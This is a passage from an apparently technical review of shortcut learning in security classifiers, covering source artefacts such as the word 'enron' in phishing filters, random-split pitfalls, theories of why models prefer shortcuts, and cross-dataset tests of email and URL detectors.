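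Near-identical emails from one campaign inflate the counts of that campaign's tokens. A random split also scatters the copies across the training and test sets. If 80% of emails go into training, a test email with three other copies in the dataset has about a 99% chance (1 − 0.2³) of having at least one of them in the training set.

In *Chasing Shadows*, Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) measured how much such overlap can raise a score. They trained a language model to find vulnerable code in three datasets, then repeated the training with a fifth of the test examples added to the training data. F1 rose by 0.08 to 0.11. The added examples were exact copies with their labels, so near-duplicates may have a smaller effect.

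### Why a random split cannot reveal the problem

A random split sends every message to the test set with the same probability, whatever its source, class or tokens. In the example, an 80/20 split would on average produce these counts:

| | Attacks with the token | Benign messages with the token |
|---|---|---|
| Training set | 360 of 400 (90%) | 15 of 7,600 (0.2%) |
| Test set | 90 of 100 (90%) | 4 of 1,900 (0.2%) |

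The one-token detector would therefore have about the same recall and precision on both sets. The counts vary a little by chance from one split to the next, but no split systematically weakens the token's correlation with the class. Cross-validation has the same limitation. It divides the data into, say, ten parts, tests on each in turn and averages the scores, which gives a steadier estimate of performance, but still on the same mixture of sources.

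In live use, the mixture changes. Let Q(s | attack) be the share of live attacks that come from source s. The detector's live recall is then

Σₛ P(t | s) Q(s | attack)

The random split estimates this sum using each source's share of attacks in the dataset, P(s | attack), instead of its share of live attacks. If all new attacks come from sources that never stamp their messages, every term in the sum is zero, so recall is zero. A test can expose the token only if it uses other sources, or the same sources divided differently between the classes.

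Random splits are still common. *PhreshPhish* (2025) found that most phishing datasets on popular hosting sites had no standard test set, and that the rest were usually split at random. For Android malware, Kan and colleagues estimated the effect of random splits using 259,230 apps from 2014 to 2018. Drebin had an F1 of 0.85 in tenfold cross-validation, but 0.47 when it was trained on the apps from 2014 and tested only on later ones. A neural network with the same features fell from 0.84 to 0.36. Shortcuts are only one possible reason for these drops. Malware also changes over time, and a random split usually puts relatives of each test sample into the training set.

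### Why more data from the same sources does not help

Ten times as many messages from archives A and B would have the same proportions, so the association would only look more certain.

Adding data helps if it changes how the sources divide between the classes, but this can take a lot of data. Archive B has about 190 benign messages for every attack. To match that ratio, archive A, which has 450 attacks and 19 benign messages, would need about 85,000 more benign messages. Discarding attacks from archive A would not work either, because 19 benign messages at that ratio would allow only a tenth of an attack. If archive A were a collection of confirmed phishing emails, it could not supply any benign messages.

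Adding a new data source can even make a classifier worse. In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained networks to diagnose diseases from chest X-rays, using images from either one hospital or two. They measured each network's worst-group accuracy, which is the lowest of its four accuracies on patients with and without the disease at each hospital. In 43% of 108 comparisons, adding the second hospital's images lowered this figure, even though the test included patients from that hospital. When the amount of training data was kept constant, the share rose to 51%.

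They blame the difference in disease rates between hospitals. A network that recognises the hospital with more disease can lean towards a positive diagnosis there, which makes it more accurate for that hospital's sick patients but less accurate for its healthy ones. In 37 of the 47 comparisons with a lower result, accuracy rose in the groups that this shortcut would classify correctly and fell in the others. The pneumonia rates in the four datasets ranged from 1.3% to 6.8%. In security, sources that contain only one class have base rates of 0% or 100%, so they offer a much stronger shortcut, though we can't tell from the X-ray results how often a security model would use it.

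### How common the problem is

The survey by Arp and colleagues was the first broad count of machine learning pitfalls in security research. It covered 30 papers published over a decade at the field's four leading conferences. Two reviewers checked each paper for ten common pitfalls and gave the authors the benefit of the doubt. The most common was sampling bias, meaning data that does not adequately represent the real security problem. It was at least partly present in 90% of the papers and fully present in 60%, according to a shorter version of the survey, *Pitfalls in Machine Learning for Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2024).

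The 20% figure for spurious correlations represents six of the 30 papers. All 30 were hand-picked to cover a range of topics, but even if they had been a random sample, the true share could plausibly lie between about 8% and 39%. The 90% figure is for sampling bias, a much broader category than sources that reveal the class, so it does not mean that nine in ten detectors had such a source available.

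The survey's case studies include the Android experiment in which "play.google.com" became a sign of a benign app. A dataset with this flaw can easily arise by accident. AndroZoo, a collection of over 11 million Android apps, takes about 80% of them from Google's Play store, but about 70% of the apps that at least ten virus scanners flag come from Chinese markets. A researcher who samples apps at random and labels them by the scanners' verdicts will therefore tend to get benign apps from the Play store and malware from Chinese markets.

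A second detector's performance in that experiment fell even more than the first's when the malware also came from the Play store, with recall dropping from 88.3% to 73.4%. Arp and colleagues then trained and tested the first detector on one market at a time, so that it could not use the market to predict the class. F1 was 0.879 for Google Play, 0.838 and 0.807 for two Chinese markets, and 0.885 for a random sample of the whole collection. The last score is only 0.006 above the score for Google Play, which is weak evidence of sampling bias by itself, though Arp and colleagues consider it a clear indication.

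Another case study concerns VulDeePecker, a neural network that looks for vulnerabilities in source code. The team examined 39,757 code snippets, 26% of them vulnerable, in which a program might write past the end of a buffer, a reserved block of memory. Some buffer sizes occurred almost only in safe code: 115 of 116 buffers of size 32, and 96 of 100 of size 1,024. Compared with the 74% of all snippets that are safe, these shares have z-statistics of about 6 and 5, too high to dismiss as chance. But these two sizes appear in at most 0.5% of the snippets, so they could not account for much of the network's performance.

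The network also could not have read the sizes directly, because its preprocessing replaces numbers with placeholders such as "INT1". An explanation method showed that it relied heavily on these placeholders and on brackets and commas, which are common in both classes. A simple linear classifier that looked only at runs of three tokens caught 96.3% of the vulnerable snippets, compared with 81.8% for VulDeePecker at the same false positive rate. Arp and colleagues conclude that the network probably combined artefacts instead of following the logic of the code. The evidence is indirect, but the preprocessing supports their conclusion because it sometimes removes the information needed to tell whether the data fits into the buffer. A correct answer in those cases must rest on something else.

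*Top Score on the Wrong Exam* (2024) found similar weaknesses in newer vulnerability datasets. A simple classifier given only word counts, not the code's structure, reached an F1 of 0.86 on BigVul but only 0.11 on DiverseVul, so the opportunity for shortcuts varies greatly between datasets. Word counts can also include real signals, such as calls to risky functions, so the 0.86 may not be due to artefacts alone.

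Data collection can leave conspicuous traces. One of the remaining case studies looked at programs that identify coders by their personal style, using entries to a programming competition. Many contestants pasted their own template into every entry, including code they never used. When Arp and colleagues removed unused code from the test files, the accuracy of two published methods fell by 48%. When the methods were retrained without that code, their accuracy was only 6% and 7% below the original, so they could learn other features.

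The other study used a recording of a simulated infection by Mirai, malware that takes over internet-connected devices. All normal activity seemed to stop when the attack began. A rule that counted packets in ten-second windows caught 99.6% of the malicious packets at a false positive rate of 0.1%, while Kitsune, a complex neural detector, caught 88.2%. The rule would probably not work on a real network, where an attack might make up a tiny part of the traffic.

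Evertz and colleagues later reviewed 72 papers from 2023 and 2024 that used large language models for security or studied the models' own security. They judged that spurious correlations affected 22 of the papers (31%), and only two of those discussed the problem. Ten papers had trained models on text or code generated by other models, and none of the ten discussed the risks.

The 20% and 31% figures don't show whether the problem has become more or less common, because the two reviews cover different kinds of systems and treat doubtful papers differently. Of the 22 papers behind the 31% figure, Evertz and colleagues rated 17 as "likely" cases, without explicit evidence, and only four (5.6% of all the papers they reviewed) as clear cases throughout. Arp and colleagues had no "likely" category and recorded doubtful papers as unclear.

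## Why does a model learn the token instead of the real signal?

When a token marks one class in a dataset, standard training is unlikely to teach a model the real signs of an attack, even though the data usually contains them too. Once the model can predict nearly all the labels from the token, learning anything harder barely improves its fit.

### How a clean token crowds out a noisy feature

Suppose a logistic regression classifier has two features and the classes are equally common. The label y is +1 for an attack and −1 for a benign message. The token x₁ is +1 if present and −1 if absent, and it matches the label in every training message. The real feature x₂, such as whether the message asks for a password, matches the label in only 80% of messages. The classifier computes a score f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and predicts an attack if f is positive.

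Training minimises a quantity called the cross-entropy or logistic loss. For one message it is

loss = log(1 + e^−m), with m = yf

Here m is the margin, which is positive when the prediction is right and grows with the classifier's confidence. Gradient descent, the usual training procedure, repeatedly moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. One message pushes the weight wⱼ by an amount proportional to

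yxⱼ / (1 + e^m)

The factor 1/(1 + e^m) is the probability the classifier currently gives to the wrong label, so a message it already classifies correctly and confidently barely changes the weights.

With both weights at zero, the average push is 0.50 on w₁ and 0.30 on w₂. The table shows how the push on w₂ would shrink if only the token's weight grew.

| Token weight w₁ | Probability given to the wrong label | Average push on w₂ |
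|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.30 |
| 2 | 12% | 0.072 |
| 4 | 1.8% | 0.011 |
| 6 | 0.25% | 0.0015 |

In practice the two weights grow together. Once w₁ is large, the push on w₂ is proportional to 0.8e^−w₂ − 0.2e^w₂, where the negative term comes from the 20% of messages in which the real feature points to the wrong class. The two terms balance at w₂ = ½ ln 4, or about 0.69. Without the token, w₂ would settle at ln 4, or about 1.39, so the token halves the weight of the real feature. The token's weight keeps growing, but more and more slowly.

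The token's weight is also larger than the real feature's from the first step on. If attackers stop using the token, every attack scores at most −w₁ + w₂, which is negative, so the classifier misses them all. A classifier that used only the real feature would catch 80% of them.

In this example, the model relies on the token because it predicts the label better than the real feature does. If the real feature also matched every label, both weights would grow at the same rate. But researchers have found models that rely on a shortcut even when another feature is equally or more predictive, and they have proposed several explanations.

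### Simplicity and starvation

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues argue in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) that networks rely on the feature with the simplest decision boundary. They measure a feature's simplicity by the fewest straight pieces a boundary needs to separate the classes as well as the feature allows. A feature that is high for one class and low for the other needs one piece, while a feature along which the classes alternate in five bands needs four. The presence of a token needs only one piece, so by this measure no feature is simpler.

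Researchers trained networks on data with one simple feature and many banded ones, each of which predicted the label perfectly. To see which features the networks used, they shuffled a feature's values among the test examples, which breaks its link to the label. Shuffling the simple feature lowered accuracy to chance, while shuffling all the banded ones did not change it, even when there were 249 of them. When the researchers removed the simple feature, the networks reached 100% accuracy, so they were able to learn the banded ones.

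The networks preferred the simple feature even when it made them less accurate. When that feature was only 95% predictive, they still ignored the perfectly predictive banded features and scored about 95% on test data. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that such demonstrations used partly artificial data because the field lacked a general definition of a feature. The prediction is hard to test on real mail because nobody can easily count the straight pieces needed to recognise deception in an email.

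Gradient starvation is one explanation for why a model learns the other features less well. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) coined the term for the way frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. In *Gradient Starvation* (2020), Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues developed the idea into a theory. Once a network classifies an example confidently using one feature, that example contributes little to learning the others, as in the table above. They proved that strengthening one feature can weaken a network's final response to another. The proof covers two classes and two interacting features, in networks so wide that their output is approximately linear in their weights.

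If confidence causes the problem, limiting it should help. Pezeshki and colleagues tested spectral decoupling, a penalty on the size of the network's scores, on handwritten digits whose colour matched the label in 80% to 90% of training images but only 10% of test images. They had deliberately mislabelled a quarter of the images, so a digit's shape was at most 75% predictive and colour was the cleaner feature, like the token in the worked example. Accuracy on the test images was 23.7% with ordinary training and 68.4% with the penalty, close to the 73.0% of a network trained without colour. These figures are somewhat optimistic because the researchers used the test conditions to choose their settings.

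The penalised network had still learned the colour. When the researchers removed the digits and left only the colour, it did as badly as the ordinary network, at 9.4%. The penalty had made it learn the shapes as well, which outweighed the colour when both were present.

*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) proves a related result for a small neural network without treating it as linear. The real signal is whether two inputs match, the same kind of pattern as the pair of header values described earlier, where neither value alone reveals the class. The shortcut is a third input that usually equals the label. The network learns the shortcut first. If examples that contradict the shortcut are rare enough, the network's growing reliance on it then suppresses the real signal, and accuracy on those examples tends to zero as the number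 of inputs grows. This happens even when there is enough data for the network to learn the real signal if the shortcut were absent.

In a simulation with 100 inputs, the signal stayed suppressed when 10% of examples contradicted the shortcut. With more counterexamples, several neurons learned the signal after about 500 steps, while others kept the shortcut. Single-class sources, which are common in security data, supply no counterexamples, and this is the most damaging case in the theory.

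### Availability and margins

Which feature a model uses depends on more than statistics. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a feature's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the label) from its availability (how easily a model can extract it from the input). They criticise the notion of strength in gradient starvation theory for mixing the two.

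In experiments on artificial data, the intended feature was 90% predictive and the shortcut was no more predictive than that, but researchers could make the shortcut more available by scaling up its values. They compared each trained network with the statistically best classifier for the same data. When both features were equally predictive, the networks relied more on the more available one. With enough scaling, they relied more on the shortcut even when it was less predictive. Deeper networks had a stronger bias, while linear models had almost none. The type of model also matters in network intrusion data, where timestamps affect decision trees and linear models differently.

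The researchers also trained an image classifier to tell waterbirds from landbirds when the background usually matched the type of bird. The classifier relied on the background more than its correlation with bird type justified. Enlarging the bird, blanking out patches of background or removing the background's colour raised accuracy on images where the background didn't match the bird. A similar experiment in security might keep a token's association with the class fixed and vary how often each message repeats the token.

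Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, found that a linear model relied heavily on a shortcut that matched the label in 90% of training examples, even though another feature matched it in all of them. The shortcut's values were ten times larger than the other feature's, and each example also contained 298 random numbers. Logistic regression trained on 1,000 examples classified all of them correctly but scored below 40% on test data in which the shortcut matched the label only 10% of the time.

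The logistic loss never reaches zero, so training keeps enlarging the margins even when every prediction is right. If a linear model can separate the classes, gradient descent tends towards the max-margin solution, which is the smallest weights that give every training example a margin of at least 1. The shortcut's values are ten times larger than the perfect feature's, so a weight of 0.1 on the shortcut adds as much to the margin as a weight of 1 on the perfect feature. The model therefore used the shortcut for most examples and memorised the random numbers to fit the rest.

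This seems to contradict Hermann and colleagues, who found almost no bias in their linear models. The random numbers probably explain the difference, because Hermann and colleagues' data contained only the two features, so a linear model had nothing it could use to memorise the exceptions. Email is more like Puli and colleagues' data in that it has thousands of rare words, any of which might let a model memorise a few exceptions.

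Puli and colleagues then changed the loss so that it rises again once a margin becomes too large. One of their real datasets, CivilComments, involves a task close to that of a safeguard model, which is recognising toxic online comments. Mentions of certain demographic groups are a shortcut in this dataset. Accuracy on the combination of label and group mention that the model handled worst rose from 60.1% to between 67.8% and 69.9%, depending on which loss they used.

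### What sets the accounts apart

| Account | What favours the shortcut | Distinctive prediction | Main tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplicity bias | It needs a simpler boundary | Networks ignore complex features even if these predict better | Artificial data; digits paired with photographs |
| Gradient starvation | Confident examples stop contributing to learning | Limiting confidence lets other features in | Coloured digits; photographs of celebrities |
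| Availability | The model can extract it more easily | Making it smaller or fainter reduces reliance, even if it is equally predictive | Artificial data; photographs of birds and celebrities |
| Margin maximisation | It gives large margins with small weights | A linear model can prefer it to a perfect linear feature, however long training lasts | Artificial data; photographs; online comments |

The gradient starvation and margin explanations overlap, because one of Puli and colleagues' modified losses is spectral decoupling, the penalty designed to prevent gradient starvation. The penalty also works on their linear task, where they show that an assumption behind the starvation theory fails. Its success is therefore not evidence for the starvation explanation over the margin explanation.

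None of these four studies used emails, attack prompts or network traffic. All four explanations would fit a filter that learns the word "enron", because the word is simple, easy to extract and highly predictive within its dataset. The example is therefore a poor test of which explanation is right.

### Inserting a token into fine-tuning data

Many current classifiers start as language models trained on a large body of text. Developers then fine-tune them, or train them further, on labelled examples. In *LoRA Users Beware*, Mateos Salles, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tested whether a planted token can control such a model's predictions. They used LoRA, a fine-tuning method that saves computing resources by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small add-on. A number called the rank sets the add-on's size.

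The researchers fine-tuned models with between 22 million and 24 billion parameters (adjustable weights) on four datasets, which covered film reviews, financial text, common-sense questions and short biographies. They inserted dates, country names or HTML tags into 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the examples of one class. Each altered example received either a single token or enough tokens to equal 5% or 10% of its length.

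A single token, a date, was enough to determine almost all of a model's predictions. Researchers trained the model on data in which every example of one class contained a date, then added a date to all 25,000 test examples. The model assigned 98.7% of them to the class that had contained dates in training. When the researchers linked the date to the other class instead, the model assigned 98.0% to that class. A data source has a similar effect when it supplies only one class and its software stamps every message.

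The effect of rank depended on how heavily the researchers altered the data. They measured reliance on the tokens as the gap between accuracy on test data with the tokens in their usual class and accuracy on clean data. With a single inserted token, the gap for the smallest model on film reviews widened as rank increased. When half the examples in one class carried tokens amounting to 10% of their length, the gap narrowed from 20.1 points at rank 1 to 7.0 at rank 64. On the common-sense questions, rank had almost no effect on the same model's gap under heavy insertion.

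In experiments by Mateos Salles and colleagues, longer training reduced the gap but did not eliminate it, and it helped most where the add-on was smallest. Extending training from 500 to 30,000 steps reduced the gap from 20.1 to 5.3 points at rank 1, but only from 7.0 to 4.3 at rank 64. They conclude that longer training does not help, though these figures are less clear-cut.

They also looked for signs of the shortcut inside the model. Language models use attention, which gives each token a weight when combining information from the text. If these weights are concentrated on an inserted date, their entropy should fall. In one pair of reviews, the entropy was 6.90 bits with inserted dates and 7.60 without. The researchers suggest investigating a dataset if one class's attention entropy is consistently below 95% of the other's.

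The threshold comes from the smallest model and film reviews, so it may not transfer to security data. Entropy also depends on message length. Attention spread evenly over 194 tokens has an entropy of 7.6 bits, while over 149 tokens it has about 7.2 bits, or 95% of that. A class whose messages were about a quarter shorter could therefore trigger the warning even if the model had learned no shortcut.

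### Where the decision happens

In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) traced how a model processes a shortcut. They fine-tuned GPT-2, a 2019 language model, to classify film reviews as positive or negative. In the training data, one actor's name appeared only in positive reviews and another's only in negative ones. Only 72 of the 24,862 training reviews (0.3%) contained these names.

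Replacing an actor's name in a test review with the name linked to the opposite verdict lowered accuracy by 33 percentage points on average. Accuracy dropped by 11 points when the names appeared in 0.1% of reviews and by 72 points when they appeared in 1%, which left the model wrong on almost every such review. The effect weakened when a name sometimes also appeared in the other class. A source that supplies a tiny part of a security dataset could therefore create a strong shortcut.

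To locate the mechanism, the researchers ran the model on pairs of reviews that differed only in a name, which was linked to a verdict in one review and neutral in the other. They copied the internal values of one component at a time from one run into the other and measured how the prediction changed. Early layers turned the name into information associated with it. A few attention heads, which carry information between positions in the text, then used the information at the name's position to shift the final prediction. The most important head was in the last layer.

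The heads come late in the network, but they use information at the name's position that already favours one verdict. GPT-2 reads from left to right, so this information cannot include anything from later in the review. When the researchers switched off the heads, the drop in accuracy shrank from 30 points to 6, and accuracy on reviews with their original actors changed by less than one point. The heads are only part of the mechanism, since copying the route from the first layer through them reproduced only 57% of the effect on positive reviews and 69% on negative ones.

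### Do larger or pretrained models escape?

Pretraining might reduce the shortcut's advantage by making the intended concept easier to extract. The evidence suggests that it often helps but does not fully prevent shortcut learning. In *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024) compared pretrained BERT with three larger pretrained Llama models from Meta. They linked labels to the word "honestly", to mentions of countries rather than cities, and to formal or casual style, among other shortcuts, then reversed each link in the test data. The table shows how far F1, averaged over the classes, fell.

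| Task and shortcut | BERT | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review ratings, "honestly" | 0.31 | 0.04 | 0.56 | 0.10 |
| Emotions, "honestly" | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.11 | 0.23 |
| Emotions, country or city | 0.43 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Emotions, formal or casual style | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.32 |

The Llama models were almost unaffected by the country shortcut, but they were still vulnerable to style. The 13-billion-parameter model had the largest fall of all on one task, although it was not statistically significant. Style may matter more than single words for safeguard models, because the harmful and harmless prompts in their training data can come from different writers or generators.

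The token-injection experiments also covered newer and larger models, with mixed results. Under heavy insertion on film reviews, the gap was about 1 point for Llama 3 8B but 12.3 points for a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model. These gaps are hard to compare because a model that already classifies 97% of clean reviews correctly can gain at most 3 points from a helpful token. A small gap may therefore reflect high accuracy instead of resistance to the shortcut. Tests avoid this ceiling if they reverse the token's link to the label or leave out whole datasets, as in the comparison of four language models described later.

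## What have email and URL filters learned from their data sources?

Logistic regression gives every word a readable weight, so its shortcuts are easier to see than those of a neural network. Chakravorty and colleagues published the main weights of their phishing filter, in which "enron" and "houston" counted as signs of legitimate mail. They trained and tested the filter on a total of 53,973 emails, and its accuracy was 95.41%.

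| Signs of legitimate mail | Weight | Signs of phishing | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| enron | −5.42 | http | 7.12 |
| vince | −4.87 | remove | 5.89 |
| language | −4.23 | info | 4.56 |
| schedule | −3.95 | click | 4.21 |
| attach | −3.67 | med | 3.98 |
| houston | −3.41 | site | 3.45 |
| meeting | −3.12 | medication | 3.12 |
| project | −2.98 | free | 2.89 |

The filter multiplies each weight by the word's TF-IDF value, which is higher if the word is frequent in that email and rare in the others. If "enron" had a value of 0.2 in an email, it would lower the weighted sum by about 1.1 and cut the odds of phishing by about two-thirds.

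Chakravorty and colleagues attribute "enron", "vince" and "houston" to the Enron archive and suggest filtering out such words. "Language" may similarly come from LingSpam, an older collection used in many phishing studies, which takes its legitimate messages from a mailing list for linguists. This is a guess, because it isn't clear that LingSpam is in this pool.

Some of the words the filter associates with phishing are marks of spam, which is a nuisance but doesn't necessarily try to steal anything. "Med" and "medication" suggest adverts for cheap drugs, and "remove" suggests the line in bulk mail that explains how to get off the list. When Chakravorty and colleagues gave the filter a marketing email they had written, it put the probability of phishing at 90.25%.

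"Http" is the oddest entry, because the researchers had removed web addresses from the emails before counting words. Some addresses must have slipped through, possibly because of how a single source was formatted. If an archive stores punctuation with spaces around it, an address begins "http : / /", and a search for unbroken addresses misses it. A later step that deletes punctuation then leaves "http" as an ordinary word, which marks emails from that archive that contain links. This is an inference, and links are also a real feature of phishing. But the researchers' web application cleans incoming mail in the same way, so it would remove an ordinary link before the filter could count its "http". The filter would therefore miss its strongest sign of phishing in most live phishing emails.

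The published class counts contradict each other. The text gives 6,388 phishing emails in the test set, while the results table gives 6,388 safe ones. The accuracy is the same either way, but the precision and recall are unreliable.

### One company's mail and one man's inbox

Researchers often pair Enron's legitimate mail with phishing emails from the Nazario corpus, which Jose Nazario collected from his personal inbox and screened by hand. In *Phishing Codebook*, Saka, Jain and colleagues (2024) call it the best-known dataset of phishing emails, but say it is not necessarily representative of what other people receive.

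The headers show that all this mail went to one person. *A Comprehensive Reexamination of Phishing Research from the Security Perspective* (Das, Baki and colleagues, 2019) reproduces the header of a fake bank email from November 2007. The delivery lines contain Nazario's address at monkey.org and the names of several mail servers in the same domain. A classifier could therefore use "monkey.org" to identify phishing, just as it can use "enron" to identify legitimate mail.

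Each archive supplies only one class, so a filter trained on only these two, with full headers, could score 100% on any random split by looking for Nazario's domain. The same rule would catch no phishing at a company where nobody has an address at that domain.

Deleting the address would not solve the problem. Das and colleagues point out that many Enron emails have only partial headers. A full set of delivery lines would therefore also mark an email as phishing. Phishers sometimes put the recipient's address in the body, and researchers have used its presence there as a feature. A filter that never sees a header might still learn "jose" from the body. The archives also come from different years, so a filter could tell them apart by dates and product names.

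*PhishSigma++* draws on both the Nazario and Enron archives. In the survey by Das and colleagues, only one paper combined Nazario's phishing emails with Enron's legitimate mail, while 14 combined them with legitimate mail from SpamAssassin, a collection made for testing spam filters.

The weight on "enron" is direct evidence that a trained model uses such a trace, while the evidence on Nazario's address shows only that the trace is available. Taking each class from a different archive does not always make a filter perform poorly on other mail. Das and colleagues describe one team that trained on Nazario and SpamAssassin emails, tested on mail from its own servers, and saw performance fall only from 99% to about 98%.

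### Testing a filter on another archive

In *E-PhishGen*, Pajola, Caripoti and colleagues (2025) made the same kind of comparison on a larger scale, with eight datasets and eight detectors. Five of the detectors use TF-IDF values: logistic regression, naive Bayes, a random forest, a support vector machine and a small neural network. The sixth is DistilBERT, a compact pretrained language model that they fine-tuned. The last two, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o mini, are large language models used as zero-shot classifiers, with instructions but no training examples.

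The researchers trained each of the first six detectors on one dataset at a time and tested it on all eight. They repeated this with five random splits and averaged the F1 scores. The table shows three of the 48 resulting rows. It also gives the F1 of a detector that flags every email. Such a detector has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the base rate b, so its F1 is 2b/(1 + b).

| Test dataset | Share labelled phishing | Flag every email | Logistic regression trained on CEAS | DistilBERT trained on CEAS | Random forest trained on Chataut |
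|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEAS | 56% | 0.72 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| Enron, version 1 | 47% | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.83 | 0.64 |
| Enron, version 2 | 49% | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.84 | 0.66 |
| LingSpam, version 1 | 16% | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.62 | 0.28 |
| LingSpam, version 2 | 16% | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.57 | 0.28 |
| SpamAssassin | 29% | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.67 | 0.45 |
| TREC | 45% | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| Chataut | 80% | 0.89 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 1.00 |

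Logistic regression trained on CEAS, a collection from 2008, scored 0.98 on held-out CEAS emails and 0.27 on one version of LingSpam. LingSpam's lower base rate explains little of the drop, because a detector that kept its CEAS recall and false positive rate would still have scored about 0.93 there. On five of the seven datasets it wasn't trained on, the classifier scored lower than flagging every email would have.

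DistilBERT generalized better than the five simpler models. When trained on CEAS, its F1 was on average 0.30 lower on the other datasets than on CEAS, while the simpler models' F1 fell by 0.43 to 0.69. Averaged over all eight training sets, the gap was smaller, with drops of 0.27 for DistilBERT and 0.31 to 0.36 for the simpler models. All these averages understate the drops because Enron and LingSpam each appear twice, and a model trained on one version does well on the other. Pajola and colleagues included the second versions as a check on their results.

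All six models trained on Chataut, a dataset released in 2024, scored within 0.03 of what they would have scored on every other dataset by flagging everything as phishing. One of them, a random forest, scored 1.00 on Chataut itself but matched the flag-everything score almost exactly elsewhere. The models had probably learned to recognise Chataut's 4,902 benign emails by some trait that other benign mail lacks, and treated everything else as phishing. The malware detectors that learned "from Microsoft" instead of "benign" made the same kind of mistake.

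### More archives, and models without training labels

A filter trained on many archives can still do poorly on a new one. Pajola and colleagues trained each model on seven datasets and tested it on the eighth, a form of leave-one-source-out testing. DistilBERT scored 0.98 to 1.00 when the test dataset was a version of Enron or LingSpam, but the other version was still in the training data. The four datasets with no second version are a fairer test, and on these it scored 0.95 on TREC, 0.72 on CEAS, 0.60 on Chataut and 0.46 on SpamAssassin.

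The scores on CEAS and SpamAssassin are again about what a classifier would get by flagging every email. DistilBERT had done much better when trained on TREC alone, scoring 0.86 and 0.84. Adding six more datasets to TREC made it worse, much as adding X-rays from a second hospital sometimes worsened the diagnostic networks that Compton and colleagues studied.

The five simpler models appear to do far better in this experiment, scoring between 0.80 and 0.98 on the dataset left out of training. These figures are hard to accept because, averaged over the eight runs, they almost equal the scores that Pajola and colleagues report for the same models on the datasets they were trained on (0.91 and 0.90 for logistic regression, for example), and some loss on an unfamiliar dataset would be normal. The two sets of results may have been mixed up.

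The zero-shot language models were not given the datasets' labels during the experiment, so they could not use them to learn which archive supplied which class. On every dataset except Chataut, Gemini scored between 0.86 and 0.91 and GPT-4o mini between 0.88 and 0.95. These results suggest that most of the emails contain enough evidence for a reader who knows what phishing looks like to classify them. The scores may be somewhat inflated, however, because archives that have been public for two decades could well have been in the models' pretraining data.

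### What else could explain the drops

Most of the emails date from before 2010, while the Chataut dataset is recent, so a model might fail because phishing has changed rather than because it learned shortcuts. Pajola and colleagues also warn that their experiment sometimes trains on newer mail and tests on older mail, which a deployed filter would not have to do.

A model can also fail on a new archive because the archives define phishing differently. Many of these collections label ordinary spam as phishing. A model trained on one archive's adverts for medicine can fail on another archive's fake bank notices even if it never relied on a company name or an address. It still wouldn't have learned the intended concept, but the fix would be better labels rather than a different mix of sources.

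Labelling errors are a particular worry with Chataut, where the two language models scored only 0.53 and 0.56. Because 80% of the emails are labelled phishing, the models could score that low only by missing more than half of those emails. Pajola and colleagues checked some of the data by hand and concluded that its labels are not foolproof. Random errors can't fully explain the low scores, because trained models scored 1.00 on the same labels, and no model can learn to predict random errors in held-back emails. The labels must follow some regular pattern that differs from what the language models classify as phishing.

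Pajola and colleagues did not report which words each model relied on, so the F1 scores are not enough to separate these causes. Their matrix is strong evidence that same-source tests overstate performance, but weaker evidence about how much of the gap comes from shortcuts.

They also built a new test set in which the legitimate and phishing emails come from the same source. They used GPT-4o mini to invent companies and employees, then to write both kinds of email for each employee. On the 11,502 English emails, models trained on a single older dataset had F1 scores between 0 and 0.73, and none scored above 0.75 when trained on all eight datasets. Flagging every email as phishing would score 0.69. Of 14 language models tested zero-shot, 12 scored 0.8 or more, and the best scored about 0.95.

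Using the same generator for both classes removes the difference between archives, but it can introduce new artefacts because the two classes came from different prompts. Language models might also detect phishing more easily when another language model generated it on request.

### Bare domains and full addresses

A URL gives a filter much less text than an email does, so a difference in format matters more. A full URL can contain a scheme such as "https", a host name, a path to a page and a query after a question mark. For years, many researchers took legitimate sites from Alexa's ranking of popular websites, which listed only domains, such as "example.com". They took phishing sites from feeds such as PhishTank, where users report full URLs, such as "example.com/login/verify.php?id=7". A classifier can therefore separate the two lists by counting slashes, without using any evidence of fraud.

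Das and colleagues warned in 2019 that this difference can inflate results. Many papers that used Alexa's ranking did not mention correcting for it. The bias can also affect features that seem more sensible than a slash count, such as URL length. A long address is a plausible sign of phishing because it can hide the real domain, but any full address is longer than a bare domain.

Das and colleagues recommended using the popular domains as starting points for a crawler, a program that follows links and records the full addresses it finds. This can create a new artefact if a few domains supply most of the URLs. When they tried it, the 50 most common domains supplied 75% of the 91,610 legitimate URLs, so a classifier could have memorised a few famous names. The corresponding share in three phishing feeds was between 12.6% and 24%. After they capped the crawl at 12 URLs per domain, the top 50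 domains supplied 2.3% of the 21,788 legitimate URLs.

Hannousse and Yahiouche (2020) followed this advice in building a public dataset, described in *Towards Benchmark Datasets for Machine Learning Based Website Phishing Detection*. They crawled 12 URLs from each of Alexa's top 500 domains and added legitimate URLs that other researchers had collected through Yandex, a Russian search engine. The phishing URLs came from PhishTank and OpenPhish. Removing duplicates and dead links left 11,430 URLs, half of them phishing, and the researchers described each with 87 features. A random forest classified 96.61% of the URLs correctly.

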